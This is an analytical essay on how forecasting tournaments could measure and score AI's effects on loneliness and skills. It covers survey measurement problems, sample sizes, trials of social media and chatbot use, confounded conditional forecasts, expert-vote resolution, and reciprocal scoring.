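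Researchers can partly check whether people's standards for distress have changed by using anchoring vignettes. Respondents read about an invented person, such as a boy who has slept badly and avoided his friends for two weeks, and rate how distressed he is. The description stays the same from year to year, so if ratings of the boy's distress rise, people's standards have probably changed. Few national surveys include vignettes, because they take time that could go to other questions. Records of behavior, such as hospital visits for self-harm, depend less on how people label their feelings, but they also change when hospitals open clinics or alter how they code a diagnosis.

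### Breaks in a data series

A long-range forecasting question depends on someone measuring the same thing in the same way for many years. The American Time Use Survey asks people to report everything they did the day before, which makes it one of the best sources on how much time Americans spend together. The 2025 survey shows that such a source can fail even if it is not discontinued.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Federal Government Shutdown* explains that interviewers collected no diaries for 30 September to 11 November 2025. When they returned, response rates were low. The bureau kept its usual weighting method, so the seven weeks of diaries from 12 November to 30 December represented the entire fourth quarter. The bureau says it can't quantify the effect, though Americans' use of time has historically varied little with the seasons.

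Geraghty and Goldstein, who made the bets on teenage life in 2036, think the reweighting inflated the figure for time with friends, because teenagers were on holiday for much of those seven weeks. The effect was probably small. If teenagers spend 50 minutes a day with friends in term time and 100 on holiday, and two of the seven weeks were holidays, the reweighting would raise the fourth-quarter average from about 58 minutes to 64, and the average for the year by less than two minutes.

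The small sample is a bigger problem. The estimate comes from 188 teenagers, who each described a single day. Many teenagers see no friends on a given day and others spend all afternoon with them, so the standard deviation might be around two hours. In that case, the margin of error would be about 17 minutes in either direction for one year and about 24 minutes for a change between two years with samples of this size, so a large rebound could be mostly due to chance.

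The Bureau of Labor Statistics still published its *American Time Use Survey* (2026) on 25 June 2026, with results for 2025, so a tournament that annuls questions only when the source stops publishing would have accepted the teenage figure. An organizer could guard against this by asking about a three-year average and setting a minimum sample size in the resolution criteria.

Pollsters also make their own results harder to compare over time when they improve a question. In 2024, Pew asked whether people had "ever used" a chatbot, and 33% of adults said they had. In 2026 it asked whether they "ever use" one, and 49% said they did. Someone who tried ChatGPT once and gave up would count under the old wording but probably not under the new one, so the true rise may be larger than 16 points. The direction is clear here because the increase was so large. If a measure of loneliness moved by one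 or two points after a similar wording change, nobody could tell whether loneliness itself had changed.

### How many people would a survey need?

LEAP's typical expert expects 15% of adults to use AI companions daily by 2030. If that forecast is right, and daily use makes each user 0.1 SD lonelier without affecting anyone else, average loneliness across the population would rise by 0.15 × 0.1, or 0.015 SD.

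To detect a difference of d standard deviations between two waves of a survey, researchers need about 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² people in each wave. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 gives the survey an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. For d = 0.015, researchers need about 70,000 people per wave. Because d is squared, halving the difference would quadruple the required sample.

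The formula is for a simple random sample, in which everyone in the population is equally likely to take part. Pollsters have to weight answers to make up for people who are hard to reach, which makes their estimates less precise. Judging by their published margins of error, Pew would need about 1.4 times as many people as a simple random sample to be equally precise, and AP-NORC about 1.9 times as many. That would raise the requirement to roughly 95,000 to 135,000 people per wave.

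Pew's 2026 survey had 5,119 respondents. Even with perfect random sampling, two surveys of that size would have only about a 12% chance of finding a statistically significant change. In about 22% of cases, they would show average loneliness falling when it had actually risen. A tournament that used them to settle the direction of change would then mark a correct forecast as wrong.

Even a change this small could matter. Suppose loneliness follows a bell curve and 20% of adults, and the same share of companion users, start above a threshold for serious loneliness. A rise of 0.1 SD among users would increase their share to about 22.9%. In a country of 200 million adults, about 875,000 more people would be seriously lonely. Asking about the share of all adults above the threshold would avoid Bond and Lang's objection to averages, but that share would rise only from 20% to about 20.44%. Because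 a yes-or-no measure also discards information, detecting the change would take about 130,000 people per survey wave.

Surveying the same people twice requires far fewer participants, because many of the differences between individuals cancel out. If loneliness scores in the two waves have a correlation of 0.7, about 21,000 people would be enough. *AI Chatbots as Companions* (Greene-Sanders, 2026), a Congressional Research Service report, suggests that Congress may consider funding long-term studies of how chatbots affect users and public health. Tournaments could also use such studies if the researchers published their measures and dates in advance. The researchers would have to keep lonely participants from dropping out, because gradually losing them would make loneliness appear to decline.

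Some government surveys are already large enough to detect small changes in loneliness. The Behavioral Risk Factor Surveillance System, a US health survey, interviews more than 400,000 adults a year, though not every state asks about loneliness. But a larger sample reduces only random error. If people became slightly more willing to admit to loneliness, and this raised the average reported score by 0.015 standard deviations, it would look like a real increase in loneliness even in a survey of a million people.

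### What subgroup questions gain and lose

The effect is easier to detect if the question covers only the people affected. Among companion users in the example, the change is 0.1 SD instead of 0.015, so researchers would need only about 1,600 users per wave. To find them, they would have to screen about 10,500 adults, about a seventh of the 70,000 needed when surveying all adults.

The group of users changes as people join it. Suppose a million early users of AI companions have an average loneliness of 6 out of 10. Over five years, the companions make each of them lonelier, and their average rises to 6.2. In the same period, two million people who are less lonely, with an average of 4, start using companions. The average for all users is now about 4.7, so a forecaster who correctly predicted harm to the early users would score worse than one who predicted improvement. The group also depends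 on how "user" is defined, which brings back the problem of wording. And it leaves out people who don't use AI but see less of friends who do.

Comparing age groups avoids some of these problems, because chatbot use doesn't determine which group a person is in. Adults under 30 are also about twice as likely as adults overall to get emotional support from chatbots, according to the Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026). If chatbots shifted the well-being of 30% of adults under 30 by 0.1 SD, the average for the whole age group would shift by 0.03 SD, and detecting that would take about 17,400 young adults per wave.

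That is a quarter of 70,000, but young adults are only about a fifth of the adult population. A general survey would need about 87,000 adults to include that many, which is more than the original 70,000. Subgroup questions therefore save money only if the pollster recruits young people specifically. Pew surveyed 723 adults under 30, enough to reliably detect a change of about 0.15 SD, which is five times the assumed effect. If an organizer checks many small groups, some will also show large changes by chance, so the organizer needs to specify the groups in the question before anyone sees the data.

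### Are skills easier to measure?

Skills can be tested more directly than feelings. A tester can take away the AI, give someone a page of problems and count the correct answers. The result doesn't depend on how candid people are or what they mean by "often", and testers can keep some problems secret and reuse them for decades.

Self-reports would be a poor substitute. Among employed people who had used AI in the past week, 20% told Ipsos that AI now does parts of their job that they used to do themselves. They may have lost the ability to do that work or just stopped doing it. Pew found that 43% of chatbot users think chatbots help their creativity and 22% think they hurt it. But a person who writes better stories with AI might not notice that they write worse ones alone.

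Tests have problems too. Bond and Lang raised the same objection to test scores in 2013, showing that estimates of how fast the gap between Black and white American children grows in early schooling depend heavily on how researchers space the scores. Asking what share of people can complete a specified task avoids this, as does asking what share are often lonely. Testers need to supervise people, since anyone who takes the test at home can ask a chatbot for the answers. Results can also fall because people stop trying. An adult who hasn't done long division in years may not make the effort for a test, especially if nothing depends on the score.

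The larger problem is that countries rarely test the skills in question. In the United States, the National Assessment of Educational Progress usually tests reading and mathematics in fourth and eighth grade every two years. Twelfth graders, who have had more time to become reliant on AI, took the tests in 2019 and not again until 2024. For adults, the main source is the Survey of Adult Skills from the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries. The survey covers literacy, numeracy and problem-solving, and its two main cycles began in 2011 and 2022.

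The average literacy score of American adults fell from about 271 in 2017, when the United States ran an extra round of testing, to about 258 in 2023, on a 500-point scale. ChatGPT came out while testers were already collecting the later results, so it can hardly have caused the decline, but many people would have blamed chatbots if the same decline had happened five years later. The decline shows that adult skills can change enough for a survey of a few thousand people to detect. With 5,000 people per wave, researchers could reliably detect a change of about 0.06 standard deviations.

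These tests leave out many abilities people worry about losing, such as writing a difficult letter or making a decision without asking for advice. A tournament organizer could pay for a short supervised test of these abilities every year or two, using the same tasks each time. Without such a test, forecasters who predict today how AI will affect adults' skills won't learn how accurate they were until the 2030s if the OECD waits another decade between cycles.

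## Can a forecast isolate the harm that AI causes?

Suppose two forecasters both predict that 12% of American adults will often feel lonely in 2030, up from 10% today. One thinks AI companions will replace friends. The other thinks AI companions will comfort people, but that remote work and high rents will isolate them by more than the companions help. If the figure comes in at 12%, both get the same excellent score, and the result doesn't show which of them was right about AI.

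AI's effect is the difference between that 12% and the share of adults who would have been lonely without AI. If that share were 11%, AI would have added one lonely adult in every hundred, but if it were 13%, AI would have helped, even though loneliness rose. Researchers have to estimate this share by comparing people or places with more AI to those with less. They have made such comparisons for social media for much longer and still disagree about how much harm it does.

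### What happens when people give up social media

In the two largest experiments, Allcott and colleagues found small gains in mood, 0.060 SD from leaving Facebook and 0.041 SD from leaving Instagram. They recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, and offered a random 27% of them $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks and the rest $25 to stay off for only the first week. Because the assignment was random, the two groups should have differed in little besides the length of the break. The Instagram result is less certain because it no longer met the researchers' threshold for significance after they adjusted for testing 61 outcomes.

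Even these trials measured something narrower than the effect of social media. People who left Instagram moved all the time they saved to other apps, and people who left Facebook moved about three-quarters of it, so the researchers were mostly comparing one app with a mixture of others. Fewer than 1% of the people they invited completed the study.

Smaller trials have often found larger benefits. *Effect of Social Media Constraints on Mental Health*, a 2026 meta-analysis, pooled 35 experiments with 7,160 participants, mostly college-aged people who cut down on social media for one to three weeks. On average, depression improved by 0.22 SD, anxiety by 0.19 and well-being by 0.36. Young people may really benefit more. The largest gain Allcott and colleagues found in any age group, 0.111 SD, was among women aged 18 to 24 who left Instagram. But in the pooled experiments the comparison group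 faced no restriction, so participants could easily guess which group was supposed to feel better. Allcott and colleagues reduced this problem by having everyone quit for at least a week.

Other reviews have found no benefit. *Taking a break from social media does not improve mental health* (Petrova, 2026) describes one that looked at people who gave up the platforms entirely. The reviews disagree partly because they combine different studies. *Social media is harming adolescents* (Haidt and Rausch, 2026) discusses a review of 27 studies that found an average effect close to zero. When other researchers split the same data by length of break, they found that breaks of less than a week worsened mental health by 0.175 SD and longer ones improved it by 0.156 SD.

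Participants may also ignore their instructions. The Association for Psychological Science's *For Young Adults, Limiting Social Media Use Doesn’t Improve Well-Being* describes experiments that asked young adults to limit their social media use, generally to 30 minutes a day. Only 10% of the 346 people given a limit kept to it in even one week. Their well-being didn't improve relative to people with no limit, but this doesn't show whether keeping to the limit would have helped. Anyone forecasting such a trial has to predict both how many people will comply and how much the limit will help those who do.

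Economists studied Facebook's effect on mental health without asking anyone to quit, by using the fact that it opened to one college after another in 2004 and 2005. They compared changes in students' mental health at colleges that had just received Facebook with changes over the same period at colleges that were still waiting. For example, if distress rose by 0.10 standard deviations (SD) at the first group of colleges and by 0.015 SD at the second, the estimated effect would be 0.085 SD. Allcott and colleagues report that the economists found a decline in mental health of that size, and point out that Facebook then had no news feed and less than a hundredth of its later users.

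### Haidt, Rausch and Odgers

Haidt and Rausch separate two questions that people often confuse. The "product safety question" is whether adolescents can use social media in the ordinary way without a substantially higher risk of harm. The "historical trends question" is whether the spread of social media in the early 2010s was a major cause of the rise in adolescent depression and anxiety that followed. They conclude that social media is unsafe and that it probably contributed substantially to the rise, but they accept the historical claim is harder to prove.

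They connect the two questions through the scale of the harm. They apply an improvement of 0.22 SD from restriction trials to a well-being questionnaire with an average score of about 51 and an SD of about 7, where a score below 41 suggests depression. If scores follow a bell curve, raising everyone's score by 0.22 SD would cut the share below 41 from about 7.7% to 5.0%, or by roughly a third. An improvement of only 0.060 SD, as in the Facebook trial, would cut the share to 6.8%, or by about 11%. The comparison is rough because that trial used a different measure and included adults of all ages, but the predicted benefit clearly depends on which trials one trusts.

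Candice Odgers has criticized Haidt's historical claim since reviewing *The Anxious Generation* in *Nature*, where Odgers wrote that the idea of digital technology causing an epidemic of mental illness "is not supported by science". Platformer's *Why social media bans are gaining steam* summarizes a later talk in which Odgers drew on studies that have followed thousands of 10- to 14-year-olds since 2008. Depressed girls used social media more, but using it didn't seem to predict later depression. Odgers sees the real crisis among adults, citing overdose deaths among American parents, which more than doubled between 2011 and 2021. Odgers would rather tax the platforms to pay for school counselors than ban teenagers from social media.

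Haidt and Rausch reply that recent large studies, including one that followed 6,595 American adolescents, find that heavy use predicts later symptoms. But neither side can establish a cause with non-experimental studies. When Allcott and colleagues applied standard non-experimental methods to their own data, the estimates differed from the experimental results in unpredictable directions and sometimes had the wrong sign.

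Haidt and Rausch report that life satisfaction among 15-year-olds fell significantly in 40 of 47 countries and territories between 2015 and 2018. American overdose deaths can't explain that decline. Social media could, but so could anything else that changed in most of those countries at about the same time. The experiments give Haidt and Rausch a reasonable case that heavy social media use harms some young people, but their case that it caused most of the decline is weaker.

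A tournament could help with the safety question by asking forecasters to predict the results of new experiments. The historical question is much harder to score. Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, compares it to asking whether an operation saved a particular heart patient. A trial can show how much the operation improves patients' chances, but not whether this patient would have died without it. Felton knows of no formal method for working out how much each cause contributed to a trend like the decline in teenagers' mental health. An organizer who asked forecasters how much of the rise in loneliness by 2035 AI had caused would have no such method for scoring their answers.

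### How a trial can miss harm to a whole community

Social media might harm people who don't use it. Suppose most teenagers in a town join a new platform and start meeting in person less often. Everyone's mood falls by 0.20 SD, whether or not they have an account, and users' mood falls by another 0.05 SD because of what they see on the platform.

Suppose researchers now pay a random selection of users to quit. Those who quit recover the 0.05 SD, but not the 0.20, because their friends are still at home on their phones. The researchers therefore measure an effect of 0.05 SD, although each user has lost 0.25. If 80% of the town's teenagers are users and the rest lose only the 0.20, the average teenager has lost 0.24 SD, nearly five times the trial's estimate. A larger trial would estimate the 0.05 more precisely but still miss the 0.20.

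The trial would also find an effect of 0.05 SD if the platform did no harm to the wider community. A small effect on individuals therefore doesn't rule out a large effect on everyone, but it isn't evidence of one.

Felton describes several ways the wider harm could arise. A teenager who has quit a platform may still be shown the same upsetting posts by friends, or pick up their anxiety. Friends may also make plans on the platform and leave the teenager out, so quitting alone could even make someone feel worse. Haidt and Rausch cite a study in which college students wanted an average of $59 to give up TikTok for a month and $47 to give up Instagram. When asked about giving up the apps along with most other students, they were willing, on average, to pay for this to happen.

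Felton adds that most trials measure what happens when people quit for a few weeks, but the worry is about children who join and stay for years. A girl who learned at 13 to compare herself with influencers may not lose the habit during three weeks offline.

Chatbots could cause the same problem. If everyone in an office starts asking AI for help instead of each other, an employee who gives up AI can go back to asking colleagues, but the colleagues will still ask a chatbot. A trial in which only that employee gives up AI would not measure the effect of losing the conversations that colleagues used to start.

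A very large trial of social media won't necessarily solve this. *Testing the Casual Impact of Social Media Reduction Around the Globe* (Rathje, Ašimović and colleagues, 2025) describes a plan for a trial of more than 8,000 people in 23 countries, with data collection throughout 2026. Participants reduce their social media use for two weeks, and the researchers measure well-being, knowledge of the news, exposure to online hostility, and attitudes toward other groups.

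The trial should show whether a short reduction improves well-being on average. If the researchers split 8,000 people evenly, they could reliably detect an effect of about 0.06 SD, or somewhat smaller if they adjust for people's earlier answers. With only about 350 people per country, they could reliably detect an effect in a single country only if it were at least about 0.3 SD. They also plan to test whether the effect varies with a country's income, inequality and level of democracy, but the 23 countries differ in many other ways, which could also explain any variation. The trial won't show what would happen if a whole town logged off for years, or what caused the decline of the 2010s, because it only tests individuals cutting back for two weeks.

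It is still a good subject for forecasters. Rathje and colleagues plan to ask academics, members of the public and others to predict the results. They removed their pilot results from the public version of the plan so that forecasters couldn't see them.

### Trials of AI, loneliness and dependence

Most of the larger trials of chatbots have compared one kind of chatbot with another. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined text or one of two voice styles with personal, impersonal or open-ended conversation. On average, participants became slightly less lonely and socialized slightly less. The trial had no comparison group without a chatbot, so the season or a holiday could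 have caused both changes.

In the study by Fang and colleagues, people who used ChatGPT more were lonelier and more dependent on it. Nobody assigned them to use it more, so lonely people may have talked for longer. The comparisons between conditions are better evidence, but they adjusted for how long people talked, which itself depended on the condition. People with the more expressive voice talked for about six minutes a day, and people with text for about four. Adjusting for time could hide any effect the voice had by keeping people talking.

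*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger trial, in which 2,028 British adults talked to an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers altered the model's internal calculations so that its replies did more or less to build a relationship with the user. People with the warmer versions felt sadder when conversations ended, by about 6 points on a 100-point scale, but their emotional health was no different from that of people with the colder versions (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05 SD).

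About 23% of participants grew more attached to the AI while liking it less, which Kirk and colleagues regard as a possible early sign of dependence. They estimate that for every 11 people who discussed emotional topics with a warm version, instead of politics with a cold one, one more would show this pattern. If a tournament had asked whether warmer AI would harm people, the answer would have depended on whether the organizer measured attachment or emotional health.

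The 21-day trial that found no overall effect on loneliness, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), did compare people who talked to Replika, a popular companion app, with people without a chatbot. But a trial with only 183 participants can reliably detect only effects of at least about 0.4 standard deviations, or perhaps 0.3 after adjusting for participants' initial loneliness.

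In a more recent trial, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, and used a browser extension to block 36 services. The 14-day break reduced loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations and led people to see others in person more often. Two weeks after it ended, they were still less lonely than the comparison group. The researchers found no significant change in emotional state or broader well-being.

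About 84% of these people used ChatGPT mainly for productivity rather than for company, and some said that during the break they asked relatives or colleagues for help instead. If AI replaces small favors as well as friendships, LEAP's question about companionship leaves out most of the people AI might isolate.

If the effect applied to all of the 49% of American adults who told Pew they use chatbots, average loneliness would be about 0.05 SD higher than without AI. This could easily be an overestimate. Zhao and colleagues recruited only people who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, and their result is imprecise (95% confidence interval roughly 0.01 to 0.19 SD). They chose the sample size to detect an effect of 0.3 SD, and trials too small to detect the true effect reliably tend to exaggerate it when they find a statistically significant effect.

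Uneven dropout is another reason for caution. About 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14% of the two-week group, so the remaining participants may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't adjust for. People who used AI for more minutes a day also didn't benefit more from giving it up, which is surprising if AI had been replacing time with other people. People who had been using ChatGPT for longer did benefit more, perhaps because it had become a bigger part of their routines.

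None of these trials lasted more than about a month. *Living with AI Companions*, which found lower well-being among people who kept using AI companions, covered about a year but did not randomly assign people to use them. Of its 1,182 Character.AI users, only 439 answered the second survey. The researchers adjusted statistically for the missing responses, but no adjustment can show how the same users would have felt without a companion.

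### Trials of AI and skills

The evidence on skills is split in the same way, between short randomized trials and longer studies without random assignment. In the 2025 Polish colonoscopy study, doctors' unaided detection rate fell by six percentage points, while the Norwegian study found no clear decline. Neither study had a randomly chosen group of doctors who continued without AI, so other changes at the clinics could have exaggerated a loss of skill or hidden one.

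In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Bastani and colleagues used random assignment to give some of nearly 1,000 Turkish high school students access to GPT-4 while they practiced mathematics. Students with an ordinary chat version scored 48% better on the practice problems than students without AI, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without it. Students with a version that gave hints instead of answers did even better in practice, and about as well on the exam as students who had practiced without AI. So a forecast of how AI tutoring will affect skills needs to specify the kind of tutor.

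Shen and Tamkin's *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026) reports a similar trial with 52 software developers learning an unfamiliar programming library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterward, compared with 67% for those without. Such a small trial could detect the difference because it was about 0.7 SD, seven times as large as the effect on loneliness in the deactivation trial.

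These results were quick and clear, so they would be easy to use in a tournament. But they concern skills that people never fully learned. An experienced programmer who stops writing code by hand may lose the ability over several years, and a same-day quiz can't measure that.

### Why a conditional forecast isn't enough

Tournament organizers sometimes try to learn about causes by asking for two conditional forecasts, such as how many people will be lonely if a state restricts AI companions and how many if it doesn't. They later cancel the question whose condition didn't come true. The difference between the two forecasts isn't necessarily the effect of the law.

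Suppose loneliness is rising in half of all states and stable in the rest. Lawmakers are more likely to pass a law where voters are worried, and the law reduces the share of adults who are often lonely by one percentage point wherever it passes.

| | States where loneliness is rising | States where it is stable |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the law passes | 80% | 20% |
| Often lonely in 2030 without the law | 14% | 10% |
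| Often lonely in 2030 with the law | 13% | 9% |

Four in five of the states that pass the law will be states where loneliness is rising. A forecaster who knows only that a state has passed it should therefore predict 0.8 × 13% + 0.2 × 9%, or 12.2%. For a state that hasn't passed it, the forecaster should predict 0.2 × 14% + 0.8 × 10%, or 10.8%.

Both forecasts are as good as they can be with that information, and a proper scoring rule would reward them. But an official who subtracted one from the other would conclude that the law makes an extra 1.4% of adults lonely, when it helps in every state. Conversely, if laws passed mostly where parents were already getting their children off chatbots, a law with no effect would appear to work.

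Asking about a particular state helps. If everyone knows that loneliness is rising there, the two forecasts will be 13% and 14%, and the difference will be correct. This works only if forecasters know everything relevant that the lawmakers know. If lawmakers act on alarming local hospital figures that the forecasters haven't seen, the law's passage will itself be a sign that things are worse than expected.

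LEAP's forecasts of life satisfaction under rapid and slow AI progress have this weakness too. A world with rapid progress might also be one with a strong economy and no major war, so a difference between the forecasts wouldn't all be due to AI.

### How random assignment makes the question resolvable

If a lottery decided which states got the law, loneliness would be rising in half of the states with the law and half of the states without it. Loneliness would average 11% with the law and 12% without it, and the difference would be the law's true effect. A tournament could then ask forecasters to predict that difference and score them when the data came in.

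Legislatures rarely assign laws at random, but schools are more willing to take part in trials. In Bradford, England, researchers planned to launch a trial in autumn 2026 that would restrict social media use for six weeks, with 4,000 pupils aged 12 to 15 taking part, according to NIHR ARC Yorkshire and Humber's *World first trial to reduce teen social media use launches in Bradford*. The University of Cambridge's *Thousands of UK schoolchildren to take part in major study* reports that half of the school year groups will get an app that limits social media (to an hour a day under current plans) and blocks it at night. Because whole year groups cut down together, the trial can measure some of the benefits that depend on friends cutting down too.

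An organizer could write a clear question about the IRL Trial: by how many standard deviations will average anxiety differ between the restricted and unrestricted year groups at the end of the six weeks? The trial's public registry entry, ISRCTN's *The IRL Trial*, already names the main outcome, anxiety as measured by the RCADS-25 questionnaire. The resolution criteria would also need to specify which published estimate counts and a date after which the organizer annuls the question if the researchers haven't published.

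Assigning whole groups makes the estimate less precise, because pupils in the same year share teachers, exams and gossip, so their answers tend to be similar. Suppose the 4,000 pupils came from 40 year groups of 100, and differences between year groups accounted for 2% of the variation in anxiety. The trial would be only as informative as one that assigned about 1,340 pupils individually. The smallest effect it could reliably detect would be about 0.15 SD, compared with 0.09 if researchers had assigned all 4,000 individually. The comparison would also miss some harm, because pupils have friends and siblings in other years.

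The trial may have little time left for a longer follow-up. Born in Bradford, a research program involved in the trial, notes that the UK government has announced a social media ban for under-16s, due to come into force by spring 2027. After that, most pupils in both groups would be under the same ban, so researchers could learn little by comparing them. A national ban that starts on a single day also leaves researchers without a comparison group of similar British teenagers who aren't under a ban.

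Governments can keep a comparison group by introducing a policy in stages. Suppose a university system buys an AI tutor for 20 campuses and draws lots to decide which ten get it this year and which wait until next year. For one year, the waiting campuses show what would have happened without the tutor. Forecasters could predict the difference between the two groups in students' supervised test scores or loneliness. The comparison ends once the second group gets the tutor, so this method can't resolve a question about the effects of ten years of use.

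Drawing lots matters because the places that adopt a technology first are often unusual. If mental health at the first colleges to get Facebook had already been worsening by 0.03 SD a year faster than elsewhere, an estimate of the harm Facebook did in one year would be 0.03 SD too high. Researchers can check whether the early and late colleges had similar trends beforehand, but they can't be sure that the trends would have stayed similar without Facebook.

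ChatGPT became available in most of the world at once, so researchers can't compare places that got it earlier with places that got it later. But companies often release new features gradually. If a company introduced a warmer chatbot personality to cities in random order, and agreed in advance to let independent researchers survey loneliness in each city and publish the results, forecasters could predict how the change affects loneliness, and the question could resolve within months.

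## Can a question be scored when no outcome settles it?

No experiment is likely to show how much lonelier AI made a whole country over ten years. An organizer who wants forecasts on that question needs something to score them against, such as a later vote by experts, other forecasters' answers or a jury's verdict. Any of these can produce a score, but a forecaster may score well mainly by anticipating those people's judgments rather than by understanding the effects of AI.

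### A vote by experts in 2030

LEAP's question about "social-cultural anomie" will resolve by a vote. At the end of 2030, the organizers will show the panel's experts the nine possible barriers to AI adoption from the 2025 survey and ask whether each one turned out to be significant. Experts who are unsure must choose the answer closer to what they believe. If 70 of 300 experts say anomie was significant, the question will resolve to 23%.

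Murphy and colleagues classify this as resolution by "ground truth", the label they also use for questions that official statistics will settle. The organizers will be able to count the votes, but the votes will record experts' opinions, formed largely from memory, on whether a backlash slowed AI adoption compared with what people expected in 2025. The rules don't require the experts to look at any data on loneliness, mental health or skills before they vote.

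Many voters will probably have made forecasts themselves. On a panel of 339 experts, one vote would move the result by only 0.3 percentage points, so nobody gains much by voting to make their own forecast come true. A shared blind spot would matter more. Experts who use AI happily and mostly know people like themselves might have predicted a low share in 2025 and might vote the same way in 2030, regardless of how AI was affecting everyone else.

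LEAP also uses its panel as a backup when data are missing. If nobody published figures on how much lesson time children spend with AI tutors, the organizers planned to ask panelists for their best estimate of the true number on the closing date. This "nowcast" is at least an estimate of a quantity, but if no one has measured that quantity, the panelists can only guess too.

### How a vote became a probability

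People can easily mistake a forecast of a vote for a forecast of the event itself. The Forecasting Research Institute made this mistake with another LEAP question, which asked what percentage of panelists would say in 2030 that AI progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. On average, experts predicted that 23% of panelists would choose "rapid". The institute originally reported this as a 23% chance that the world would most closely match the rapid scenario.

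A reader, Yarrow Bouchard, noticed the problem. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by the pseudonymous blogger titotal, then showed that the report had mixed up three quantities. The survey asked what share of panelists would choose "rapid", a footnote described the answers as the probability that the panel would choose it, and the main text presented them as the probability of rapid progress.

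The chance that something is true can differ a lot from the chance that a panel will judge it true. In one of titotal's examples, a forecaster gives rapid progress a 23% chance. The forecaster also thinks the panel would choose "rapid" 90% of the time if progress was rapid and 20% of the time if it wasn't. The chance that the panel chooses "rapid" is then 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or 36%.

The question about anomie could mislead readers in a similar way. Suppose Ana thinks there is a 20% chance of a serious backlash. If it happens, she expects 80% of panelists to call it a significant barrier. If it doesn't, she expects 10% to do so. If the organizer scores squared errors, her best forecast is the average, 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 10%, which is 24%. Ben is sure there will be no serious backlash but expects 24% of panelists to say there was one. He and Ana give the same forecast, even though she thinks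 a serious backlash is possible and he doesn't. If the organizer scored absolute errors instead, Ana's best forecast would be 10%, even though her beliefs are the same.

After titotal raised the error, the institute corrected the report, which now says the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. Ezra Karger, one of the project's leaders, defended asking about the panel because some people would call progress rapid no matter what happened, and it is still useful to know what they expect other experts to conclude. The organizers also wanted a question they could score. titotal accepted that scored questions are useful but recommended also asking people for their own probability.

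The new wording describes the question correctly, but it can't fix the answers of forecasters who misread the question. At least one superforecaster admitted misreading it, and nobody knows how many others did. Karger argued that the error had no large effect on the paper's main findings, and titotal agreed that it didn't invalidate the rest of the report.

### Predicting what another group will predict

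With intersubjective scoring, an organizer scores forecasters against other people's answers instead of an observed outcome. The organizer doesn't have to wait until 2030, because those people can answer now. LEAP didn't use intersubjective scoring in its first three surveys, but Murphy and colleagues plan to try it.

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposed a simple way to score questions that no outcome settles. The organizer divides people with good forecasting records into two groups that can't communicate, and asks each person to predict the other group's median forecast. If the question is how much AI companions have raised average loneliness, and the other group's median is 0.06 SD, a forecaster who said 0.05 SD scores better than one who said 0.20 SD.

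This rewards honesty if forecasters trust the other group to be careful and skilled. They can then expect its median to be close to the truth, so their best guess about the truth is also their best guess about the median. But forecasters could also do well by all being lazy. Karger and colleagues imagine three people forecasting how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. If all three say zero, they agree and collect the prize. They could also agree on 100 million after a quick search, or on 500 million after serious work. But if everyone knows that at least one of them always does the serious work, the others can only match that person's forecast by doing it too.

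Another difficulty is that forecasters have an incentive to leave out anything they know that the other group doesn't. Someone who has read an obscure study showing great harm would lose money by relying on it. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share information. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the study, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. That chance is higher if the team members all read the same journals.

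### Does reciprocal scoring work?

In June 2021, Karger and colleagues tested the method on 1,284 people, who forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including Covid cases, the weather and oil prices. They randomly assigned people to three groups. The first competed for $100 prizes by coming closest to the actual outcomes, the second competed by coming closest to a superforecaster panel's forecasts, and the third entered a prize draw in which accuracy didn't matter.

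People who tried to match the superforecasters (the reciprocal group) were about as accurate as people scored on outcomes. Relative to the average error in the prize-draw group, the median person's error was 0.52 SD lower in the reciprocal group, 0.53 SD lower in the group scored on outcomes, and 0.34 SD lower in the prize-draw group itself. On a measure that covered all five percentiles people gave, the reciprocal group did slightly worse than the group scored on outcomes, so it may have been a little worse at expressing uncertainty.

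This is good evidence that predicting other people's forecasts can motivate as much effort as predicting events. But the 17 superforecasters whose answers the others were trying to predict were competing for a prize based on the actual outcomes, so they had a reason to predict those outcomes accurately. If the question were whether AI had made people lonelier, no outcome would settle it, and neither group would have that reason because each would only be predicting the other's answers.

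A second study by Karger and colleagues was closer to this situation. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters predicted how many Americans would die of Covid, and how that number would change under 13 policies or combinations of policies. They had to assume each policy took effect immediately and nothing else changed. This avoided a problem with ordinary conditional forecasts, in which the passing of a law can itself be a sign that things are bad.

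The two teams ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83, but both forecast far too few deaths. Their combined median forecast for 2020 was 280,000, and the actual number was nearly 379,000. For 2021 they predicted about 110,000, and almost 317,000 people had died by the end of September. People discovered the error because governments count deaths. A similar error in forecasting how many people AI will make lonely could go unnoticed, because there is no such count.

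The rankings could still be right even though the totals were wrong. Karger and colleagues compared the rankings with later research and found that the two partly agreed. Other researchers also concluded that banning large gatherings did relatively little. But the teams thought a strict three-week stay-at-home order would save more lives than any other single policy, and several studies found weak evidence for such orders, though the orders they examined were often less strict.

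In an anonymous survey afterward, 12 of 19 forecasters said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said they had sometimes reported a forecast that differed from their true belief, typically by about 15%.

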